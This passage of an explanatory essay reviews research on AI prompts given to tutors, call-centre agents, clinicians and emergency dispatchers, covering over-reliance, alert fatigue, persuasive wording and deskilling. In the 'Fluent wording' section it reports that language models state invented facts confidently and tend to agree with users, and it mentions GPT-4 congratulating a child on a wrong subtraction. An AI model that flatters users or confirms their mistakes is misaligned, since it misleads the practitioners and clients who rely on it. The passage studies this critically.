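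This is far larger than anything in the AI studies. Critics reply that the lottery didn't test the script itself, because it gave out places at schools that differed from their neighbours in many ways. Bridge teachers worked longer hours for lower pay. Managers monitored them every day, and a central office ran the schools' finances and buildings. In a country where teachers were often missing from class, having a teacher in the room for more hours could raise scores a good deal, whatever the tablet told the teacher to say.

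The critics are right that the lottery tests the whole package, which Gray-Lobe and colleagues describe as standardised, and can't isolate the effect of the lesson guides. That would require comparing Bridge schools that had the guides with Bridge schools that kept the same hours and monitoring but let teachers plan their own lessons. The script's defenders can fairly answer that the parts depend on each other. Monitoring is easier when every teacher should be at the same point in the script, and teachers with ten days' training would struggle to plan the extra hours alone. But this dependence is also a reason not to expect the same gains from an AI tool that a school adds to what it already does.

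Researchers have tested Direct Instruction, Engelmann's scripted method, in many more studies and many more places. *The Effectiveness of Direct Instruction Curricula* (Stockard, Wood and colleagues, 2018) pooled 328 studies from 1966 to 2016. The average effects on reading, maths, language and spelling were all about half a standard deviation or more, roughly twenty times the gain that Wang and colleagues projected for Tutor CoPilot. Pupils who spent longer in the programme gained more, and most of the gain lasted after it ended. The evidence that pupils felt better about themselves or about school was weaker.

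This estimate may be too high. Stockard worked for the National Institute for Direct Instruction, which promotes the method, and many of the studies weren't randomised. An earlier review by Borman, Hewes and colleagues (2003), *Comprehensive School Reform and Achievement*, compared 29 programmes for reforming whole schools. It placed Direct Instruction among the three with the strongest evidence, but put the average effect at about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is still a worthwhile gain for a school.

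Direct Instruction is also a package, with training, regular coaching, and groups of pupils at a similar level, so the reviews don't show how much of the gain comes from the fixed wording. They still make it hard to argue that following a script must be bad for pupils, at least in the basic skills these studies mostly measured. The evidence applies less well to AI prompts, because nobody has tested their wording on pupils beforehand.

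### Who gains most

In the call centre, the least skilled and least experienced agents gained most, resolving about 30% more issues per hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Newer agents also became less likely to quit, and agents kept some of their gains during software outages. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

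Tutor CoPilot shows the same pattern. Children with lower-rated tutors passed the test in 56% of sessions without the tool and 65% with it. For the least experienced tutors, the figures were 61% and 68%. With the tool, these tutors' pupils did at least as well as the best tutors' pupils did without it. But when Wang and colleagues tested directly whether the tool helped low-rated tutors more than high-rated ones, the extra benefit was about 6 points with a margin of error of about 7, so it could be chance. The call-centre study had many more practitioners, which makes the pattern easier to believe.

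This is probably because the best practitioners already do what the prompts suggest. The call-centre model was trained on the work of the company's top agents, so its suggestions offered them little that was new. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these agents still followed the suggestions more and more, which slightly lowered the quality of their chats. This could later affect other agents' customers, because the model needs new examples of good work and the best agents were supplying fewer of them.

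The health workers in Kano hardly improved with prompts, even though they lacked a doctor's training and most of their plans contained an error. So a lack of expertise isn't enough to make prompts useful. One difference is that the call-centre model had trained on the same company's chats and could read every word the customer typed. The model in Kano had general medical knowledge and a health worker's summary, and it couldn't supply a symptom that nobody had asked about. A novice probably gains a lot only when the prompt supplies what that novice is missing.

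Some process gains reach clients and others don't, partly because the practitioner's work is closer to the client's result in some jobs than in others. In technical support, the job is done once the customer can log in, so better help leads almost directly to a better result. In tutoring, a better question has to improve the student's understanding, and the student has to retain it until the exit test and then until the end of the year. At Penda, about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover, and much of what happens to the others depends on things outside the clinic, so even a real improvement in diagnosis may not show up in the overall failure rate.

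All these AI models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, and Agweyu and colleagues say readers should treat their result as a benchmark for its time. Stronger models should help most where the advice was poor, as with anaemia tests in Kano. They may add less at Penda, where the advice was already mostly sound and clinicians often followed only part of it.

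## Can practitioners tell a good prompt from a bad one?

Penda's clinicians had the final say on every decision, and they often ignored advice that experts thought was sound. Giving practitioners the final say protects clients only if they can tell which prompts to refuse. They can over-rely on a tool by following wrong advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting right advice. Psychologists also call over-reliance on a machine "automation bias". Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a behaviour and distinguish it from trust. A practitioner can distrust a tool and still follow it to save time.

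### When overriding beats obeying

A small model shows how much discernment a practitioner needs. Suppose a prompt is right with probability p, and the practitioner working alone is right with probability h. The practitioner follows right prompts with probability a and wrong prompts with probability b. On departing from a prompt, they use their own judgment and are right with probability h. Their accuracy is then:

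p[a + (1 − a)h] + (1 − p)(1 − b)h

When the prompt is right, the practitioner can succeed by following it or by reaching the right answer alone. When the prompt is wrong, they can succeed only by departing from it. Someone who obeys every prompt is right with probability p, so overriding does better only if:

(1 − p)(1 − b)h > p(1 − a)(1 − h)

The left side is what the practitioner gains by rejecting incorrect prompts, and the right side is what they lose by rejecting correct ones. For example, a tool might be correct 92% of the time and a practitioner working alone 70% of the time.

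| Practitioner | Right prompts followed | Wrong prompts followed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works alone | – | – | 70% |
| Refuses one prompt in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 89.8% |
| Weak discernment | 90% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Obeys every prompt | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Strong discernment | 90% | 20% | 93.7% |

The practitioner with weak discernment does much better than they would alone, but slightly worse than if they had followed every prompt. To match that result, they would have to refuse about half the wrong prompts. This is hard because only 8 prompts in 100 are wrong, and the practitioner could mistakenly refuse any of the other 92.

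The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for practitioners to do better by using their own judgment than by always following it. If the tool were right only 75% of the time, even the practitioner with weak discernment would score 80%, five points more than by always following it. If it were right 98% of the time, someone who refused one right prompt in ten would do worse than by always following it, even if they caught every wrong one. The argument that practitioners should have discretion because humans catch the machine's mistakes is therefore likely to weaken as models improve, unless practitioners also get better at recognising good advice.

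A manager can't tell from an adherence log how well a practitioner distinguishes good prompts from bad ones. The practitioner with weak discernment follows 88% of all prompts and the one with strong discernment follows 84%, so a manager who rewards adherence would favor the one with weak discernment.

The model treats all errors as equally serious, although missing a heart attack is worse than ordering a needless test. It also assumes that the practitioner's own judgment is as good when the prompt is wrong as when it is right, but the cases the software gets wrong may well be harder for the practitioner too.

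### Following wrong advice

A well-known experiment on over-reliance in medicine dates from 2023, before most doctors had used a language model. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the grades themselves. The grades were correct for the first 10 mammograms, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

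When the suggested grade was wrong, the least experienced readers graded 19.8% of mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% when it was right, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. Moderately experienced readers graded 24.8% and 81.3% correctly, and very experienced readers 45.5% and 82.3%. Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still graded more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

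The readers also got about a fifth of the mammograms wrong when the right grade was on the screen, so the same people relied on the tool too much and too little in one sitting. However, nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, a rate that no hospital should accept from a real product. The experiment shows how much a trusted tool can mislead people, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

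Clinicians may follow incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system is unreliable. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which they did so.

Doctors with training in AI make the same mistake with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and chose the right main diagnosis in 76.1%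 of cases, compared with 90.5%.

About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores cover all six cases but only three had errors, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice the average loss. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

Doctors did better when the advice came with separate information about where to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked on cases with similar planted errors in recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Some of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three different models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

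#### Who resists

Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead researcher's university department, reports that explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for bad advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

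Xu's explanation is that experts can compare the AI's reasons with what they already know, while for beginners those reasons may be most of the evidence they have. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* fits this explanation. Suggestions from a language model helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. This complicates the argument that prompts spread expertise, because the practitioners who gain most from good prompts are also the least able to spot bad ones.

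Expertise protected the primary care clinicians in the skin-diagnosis experiment better than it protected the mammogram readers, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. One possible reason is that a fact can refute a wrong diagnosis more easily than a wrong grade on a scale where neighbouring grades look alike. Physicians in Xu's study were not immune, and they deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view.

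### Both errors in the same doctors

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both over-reliance and under-reliance among 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI tool called CORA with the sources it cited. They rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

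The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and CORA was wrong. Doctors who deferred blindly would have switched nearly every time in both cases, so these doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

The doctors would still have done better by always following CORA's advice. The published figures imply that CORA was right on 644 of the 736 occasions (87.5%) when it gave a doctor an answer, while the doctors finished with 608 right. They got 31 answers right by rejecting wrong advice, but got 61 wrong by rejecting correct advice.

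The same figures cast doubt on the model's assumption about the practitioner's own judgment. Working alone, the doctors were right 73% of the time when CORA was right but only 52% of the time when it was wrong. If the practitioner with strong discernment in the earlier example, working alone, were right only half the time when the prompt was wrong, their lead over always following the prompt would shrink from 1.7 points to 0.4.

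The doctors seem to have judged the advice largely by its citations, which was sensible. On the questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But this signal failed badly when CORA was wrong and a source seemed to support its answer. Doctors who had been right then kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the wrong answer.

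These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random, so doctors who were already wavering may have read the sources more generously. Still, the result suggests that checking sources gives practitioners only limited protection, because a source can be real and relevant without justifying the answer that cites it. A tutor or clinician has even less time to notice this during an encounter.

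*AI Consilium* (2026) describes the same gap in other trials. Doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a later trial on patient care decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it, but didn't clearly outperform the model alone. Similarly, in Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI scored slightly higher than the doctors who used it. These results don't prove that a hospital should remove the doctor, because written cases already contain the relevant facts, while a doctor seeing a real patient has to find them.

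### Rejecting right advice at Penda

The best evidence on under-reliance in live encounters comes from the trial of AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of family physicians review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate and 42 pieces unsafe or inappropriate, but clinicians fully followed it in only 195 cases. The panel considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

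The 71.6% covers decisions to follow the advice as well as decisions to depart from it, so it is not exactly the rate of bad overrides. But even if all 195 clinicians who fully followed the advice were wrong to do so, 521 unjustified decisions would remain among the 805 cases where clinicians followed it partly or not at all. The panel therefore judged at least about 65% of those departures unjustified.

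There are reasons to think the clinicians did better than that. "Safe and appropriate" is a weaker standard than "right and necessary", and a suggestion to add a test could be safe but pointless. A clinician who followed part of the advice may have followed the part that mattered. The clinicians had also met their patients, and in Kano, doctors who had met the patients saw much less benefit in the AI's advice than academics who read only the notes. At Penda, patients whose clinicians never saw the alerts did about as well as the others.

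But a red alert appears only when the software disagrees with what the clinician has written, so clinicians are probably wrong more often in these cases than in their other work. This makes refusing advice more likely to be a mistake. If the practitioner with strong discernment were right only 40% of the time without advice, they would score 89%, three points below someone who always follows the advice.

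The review also leaves out errors the software didn't flag. Automation researchers distinguish errors of commission, such as acting on bad advice, from errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the system didn't raise it. A clinician who sees a green tick and stops looking makes an error of omission, which a review of red alerts can't detect. Physicians found many treatment errors in Penda visits that ended green, but nobody knows how many the clinicians would have noticed without the green tick.

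Practitioners probably refuse good advice so often partly because they prefer their own opinions. People who receive advice typically move only about 30% of the way towards it, according to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Ibrahim and colleagues also point to "algorithm aversion", in which people stop using accurate recommendations because they have seen a machine make mistakes or because they overrate their own ability.

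### Alert fatigue

After seeing many false or unimportant prompts, some practitioners start to ignore correct ones too, a tendency known as alert fatigue. This may happen because people stop noticing prompts that appear constantly, or because they notice a prompt and reasonably conclude that it is probably another false alarm. Fewer prompts would help with the first problem, but only more accurate prompts would help with the second.

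Even good software can produce mostly false alarms when the event it is meant to detect is rare. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a program at an emergency call centre in Copenhagen. The program analysed each call as it happened and estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The program detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers, and wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the other calls. But cardiac arrests make up so few emergency calls that most of the program's alerts were still false.

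That sounds accurate, but cardiac arrests are rare. Of every 10,000 calls, about 66 involved one, and the program caught 56 of these. It also flagged 2.6% of the other 9,934 calls, or about 258. Dispatchers would therefore see about 314 alerts, 82% of them false. For at least half the alerts to be true, the program would have had to flag no more than about 0.6% of calls without a cardiac arrest.

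Between September 2018 and December 2019, dispatchers saw the alerts on only a randomly chosen half of the flagged calls. Among calls that turned out to be cardiac arrests, they recognised 296 of 318 (93%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90%) without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They missed 22 arrests despite seeing an alert. The program raised its alert after about 1.4 minutes on average, and dispatchers recognised the arrest after about 1.7 minutes whether or not they could see the alert.

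Alert fatigue could explain this result, but the dispatchers, most of them nurses, may instead have trusted their own judgment over the alerts from the first day. To tell which happened, we would need to know whether they heeded fewer alerts as the months passed. The result does show that an accurate detector can fail to help its user, even when its advice is live, brief and about only one thing.

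The dispatchers' caution looks sensible if all errors count equally, because obeying an alert would have been right less than one time in five, but it looks worse if missing a cardiac arrest counts for more than a false alarm. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both halves of the trial, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Many people would accept that for a condition that kills within minutes, though an ambulance sent to a false alarm is unavailable for somebody else. An employer that wants practitioners to act on alerts that are usually false should explain this reasoning, because practitioners who have only their experience to go on will learn to ignore the alerts.

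Emergency services have continued to use the technology. The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (2026) reports that Seattle fire officials rebuilt their process for taking 911 calls with custom software from Corti. Danish research had found that Corti's AI detected cardiac arrests faster than dispatchers did, but with more false positives.

Most of the advice behind Penda's alerts was sound, so a clinician would be wrong to discount them the way a dispatcher might discount a cardiac arrest alert. But based on figures from Penda's first study, a busy clinician would see about two alerts an hour, and people can get used to ignoring alerts at that rate whether or not the advice is sound.

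### Seconds to decide

Most of the experiments on over-reliance gave people several minutes per case, but Rosbach and colleagues tested judgments made in ten seconds. They asked 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they had a ten-second limit for half the images. The AI was a working program whose estimates were very accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for many of the others.

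The researchers measured how far each final estimate moved towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted). Someone who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

Giving more weight to advice under pressure isn't necessarily a mistake. If the adviser is about as good as you are and reached its view independently, moving halfway toward that view is roughly the best you can do. The participants' own estimates also got worse under time pressure. Without AI, their average error rose from 13.6 percentage points with no countdown to 15.3 with one. With AI, the error was smaller and rose less, from 11.7 to 12.2, but the study was too small to show that AI reduced the effect of time pressure.

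But participants also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was wrong, though somewhat less. Rosbach and colleagues looked at a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an incorrect AI estimate moved a participant from the correct side of the threshold to the incorrect side. A correct AI estimate moved a participant the other way in only 29. So the AI improved the average estimate but did slightly more harm than good in deciding whether a sample met the minimum for the test.

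The countdown didn't make these reversals more common, with 19 in each condition, but it made the mistaken estimates less accurate. They were 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though this comparison rests on very few cases. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled people.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which matches the dermatology results. A countdown is an artificial source of pressure, though. In a busy laboratory or clinic the pressure comes from the queue, and a pathologist can spend a minute on one difficult slide and hurry through the next. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied on automation less when time was critical, so a rise from 0.48 to 0.54 in one task is weak evidence of what a tutor will do when a child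 is waiting.

### A client watching

Almost all the experiments with planted errors used written cases or still images, because researchers can't ethically give a clinician deliberately wrong advice about a real patient. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has exposed sonographers to wrong suggestions during a live scan, and that its warnings to them are extrapolated from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. Copenhagen's dispatchers had a real caller on the line whether or not the alert appeared, so the trial can't isolate the caller's effect.

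Claims about how a watching client affects a practitioner's judgment are therefore mostly inference. The client's presence could plausibly cause over-reliance on prompts before the practitioner has spoken and under-reliance afterwards. A tutor who hasn't yet answered may accept the finished reply on the screen too readily because a child is waiting. A clinician who has already told a patient the plan has a reason to dismiss a prompt that contradicts it, even if the prompt is correct.

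Clients also give practitioners information that no written case contains. A tutor who sends a confusing question usually finds out within seconds from the child's answer, which should help the tutor learn which prompts to distrust. Clinicians don't get such quick feedback, since a patient with the wrong diagnosis often goes home satisfied. If people learn to recognise bad advice through feedback, tutors and support agents should become better at it than clinicians, but researchers would have to follow all three groups over time to find out.

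### Fluent wording

Language models answer in well-written paragraphs, whereas older decision aids gave a number, a grade or a warning light. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that people mistake the polish for reliability. Models can state invented facts as confidently as true ones, and they tend to agree with the user, which makes an existing mistake feel confirmed. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias but says that the studies it found did not test this directly.

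Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested the effect of wording on 320 people recruited online. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

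Explanations did not make people more accurate. A neutral explanation made them follow the AI more often than the prediction alone did, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to ignore it. An extremely persuasive explanation increased reliance less than the neutral one, perhaps because its exaggeration put people off, and it also slowed them down. The neutral explanation, which misled people most, used the same ordinary, reasonable prose that a well-designed prompt would use.

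These participants were members of the public, guessing about strangers from a table of facts. The physicians in Xu's study resisted fluent explanations that misled lay people, so professionals may be less easily misled in their own field. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) finds that almost every kind of explanation researchers have tested changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

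Live prompts may add a risk that none of these experiments covers. When an AI suggests a grade or a diagnosis, the practitioner still has to put it into words for the client, and may notice a problem while doing so. A tutor can skip that step by sending a suggested chat reply as written. Researchers could test this without putting a child at risk by giving tutors simulated chats with a few bad suggestions, some as finished sentences and some as short notes, and counting how many of each kind reach the simulated child.

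Researchers would first have to decide which suggestions are bad, and this is harder in teaching than in medicine because a medical error is usually easier to define than a poorly chosen question. GPT-4's congratulations to a child who thought that 15 minus 6 is 11 were plainly wrong. But if a prompt offers a hint where an experienced teacher would have asked the child to explain, the hint may be second best, or it may be better for that child on that day. In such cases, p, a and b in the model have no clear values. Researchers could ask experts to rate the suggestions, but experts disagree too, as the physicians who rated Penda's visits did.

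## Does skill grow or fade under prompting?

Practitioners catch a bad prompt mainly by comparing it with what they already know, which is probably why medical students followed wrong diagnoses more often than experienced doctors did. Months of prompting could increase or reduce that knowledge.

A practitioner may learn from prompts, much as an apprentice learns by watching. An experienced practitioner may lose a skill because the tool now does that part of the work, which researchers call deskilling. A beginner may never acquire the skill because the tool was there from the start, which some call never-skilling. All three can do equally well while the tool is on, so only their unassisted performance can tell them apart. Suppose three tutors respond well to a child's mistake this often:

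| Tutor | Before the tool | With the tool on | A year later, with the tool off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from prompts | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| Deskilled | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Never-skilled (a new hire) | 30% | 80% | 40% |

The new hire improved from 30% to 40%, but another new hire who worked for the same year without the tool reached 60%. Anyone who looked only at the first hire's figures would see improvement and miss the shortfall. A study of deskilling can therefore compare practitioners with their own past performance, but a study of never-skilling needs a comparison group.

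Few studies of AI advice run either test. De Jong points out that most measure accuracy, trust and reliance straight after a single session, and even the longer ones tend to test whether people rely on the AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it. Asking practitioners won't settle the matter, because people can misjudge their own performance. De Jong also cites work in which language models improved people's results but left them overconfident about their accuracy. AI researchers have paid deskilling less attention than economists and medical researchers have. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the subject.

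### Learning from prompts

In their call-centre study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that new agents with the assistant caught up with far more experienced colleagues within two months. But the new agents had the assistant throughout, so they could have achieved the same result without learning anything if the software was supplying the answers.

The researchers got a better test from the assistant's outages. These could last from a few minutes to a few hours, and could affect agents who logged in after a crash but not colleagues who had signed in earlier. On 10 September 2020 an engineer running a load test brought the system down. The assistant normally offers no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, but that morning the share rose to almost 100%.

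During outages, agents who had been using the assistant still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. The gain was 10% to 15% when the assistant was working. It is unlikely that agents really did better without the tool, so the outage figure is probably imprecise. Outages were rare, and the chats that came in during them may have been different.

How the gain changed over time is more informative. When the assistant was working, agents sped up as soon as they got it and stayed at about that level. During outages, agents who had used it for a month were hardly faster than before they got it, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. This is roughly what one would expect if the agents were learning, since software should help at once and skill should build up slowly.

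Agents' gains during outages also depended on how they had used the tool. Those who followed many suggestions in their first month were faster without it, while those who mostly ignored them were not, even after long access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. An agent who never pauses to recap the problem, for example, won't find out that customers like a recap. Before the assistant was introduced, a manager might tell an agent to cut handling time without explaining how.

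Critics in Braverman's tradition would expect the reverse, that the agents who followed the most prompts would lose the most when the prompts stopped. However, agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed them most closely may have been more eager to learn. The outage analysis also measures only how long chats lasted, because the researchers couldn't see whether each chat had solved the problem. A short chat may mean a quick diagnosis or an agent who gave up. The result is encouraging about speed but is weak evidence about judgment.

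#### Fewer red alerts in Nairobi

Penda's clinicians also seemed to learn from prompts. As the first study went on, fewer of their visits had a red result on AI Consult's first check of any part of the notes. Early alerts could explain this without any lasting learning, since a clinician warned about a thin history asks more questions and then writes a better diagnosis in the same visit. To test this, Korom and colleagues looked at the history checks alone, which come early in the visit, and found a similar fall.

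That makes learning more likely, but clinicians still knew that a check was coming, and people may write more careful notes when they expect a check. Penda could test this fairly easily because its software can already run silently. It could hide the alerts from experienced users for two weeks and count how many red ones would have appeared. If the rate stayed as low as it had been with the alerts showing, the clinicians would have learned something that didn't depend on being warned. Physicians would also need to examine some of the patients, because better notes don't always mean better care.

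#### After the earpiece comes out

Coaches who speak to teachers through an earpiece generally intend the coaching to be temporary. A North Carolina official told Education Week that teachers changed their practice within five to ten minutes while a coach was speaking to them. This shows that the advice was easy to follow, but showing that the teachers learned would require observing them later without the coach.

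*How Are They Now?* (Rock, Schumacker and colleagues, 2014) compared recordings of a small group of teachers before, during and after earpiece coaching, and reported that the improvements lasted. The study had no uncoached comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from another year or two in the job. Such studies also tend to count things a coach can prompt in a few words and a teacher can turn into habits, like praising pupils or giving them more chances to respond. It's harder to see how a whispered prompt would teach someone to work out why a particular child is confused, and counting praise wouldn't show whether a teacher had learned to do that.

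### Losing a skill

The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works, which is a very simple kind of live prompt. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

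Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software then turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

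| Period | AI | Examinations | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the software arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Detection fell at all four centres. If routine use of AI caused the fall, it led doctors to miss adenomas in roughly one in 17 patients they saw without the software.

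The best reason for doubt, also in the table, is that detection was lower than before even on days when the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues take this to mean that the software helps doctors whose skill it has already reduced. But something else could have lowered detection on every day, and they name a possible cause. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in a three-month period rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with that many more patients may well look less carefully, with or without AI. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment didn't capture.

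Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, that it lacked data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends drawing the camera back out and looking, which would have shown whether the doctors were hurrying. Zhou also finds it unclear whether every later patient examined without AI was randomly assigned to that group. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

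Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate at the centre that had the highest beforehand, 39.7%, fell by 12 points. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). If the doctors did get worse, it seems to have been mostly at finding less dangerous growths.

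Doctors with 28 years of experience are also unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. If the effect is real, they more likely stopped looking as hard. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was helping. The cause matters for what an employer should do, because attention might recover after a week or two without the tool, whereas lost knowledge would need retraining. A study could distinguish lapsed attention from lost knowledge by following the doctors for a month after switching the software off.

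If exposure to AI lowers detection when doctors work without it, some of the benefit that earlier trials found would be an illusion. A doctor who used the software on Monday and worked without it on Tuesday would do worse on Tuesday than a doctor who had never used it, so the software would look more helpful than it is. Zhou thinks this explanation is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the comparison groups had used the software. There is also evidence against a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's result a reassuring signal for colonoscopy with AI.

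Differences in the prompts and feedback they received could explain why the call-centre agents seemed to gain skill while the Polish doctors seemed to lose it. A suggested reply gives the agent an example of a good answer, and the customer's next message shows whether it worked. A mark on a screen shows the doctor where to look but not how to search, and nobody tells the doctor about an adenoma that everyone missed.

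#### Pilots

This concern is much older in aviation, because autopilots fly most of a modern airline flight and pilots must take over when the automation fails. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying by hand, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

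That result is worrying for live prompting, which takes over thinking more than manual work. A tutor who sends suggested replies for a year risks losing skills like the ones the pilots had trouble with, which were keeping track of the situation and deciding what comes next. The study included only 16 pilots and had no test from before they started using automation, so it can't show how much skill each of them had lost.

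Airlines can check whether pilots' skills have faded, because pilots return to the simulator regularly and an examiner can switch off the automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage more flying by hand. A tutoring company could do something similar without a simulator by turning prompts off in one session in ten, though the children in those sessions might get slightly worse help.

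### Never acquiring it

The doctors and pilots already had their skills. The closest experiment on whether beginners acquire a skill while using AI involves programmers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, a package of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a large difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and they didn't finish the work significantly faster.

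Screen recordings showed that the losses were concentrated among engineers who delegated the work to the assistant. Those who used it to engage with the material learned about as much as engineers without it. The researchers didn't assign these approaches, so engineers who were less interested in the library may have been more inclined to delegate.

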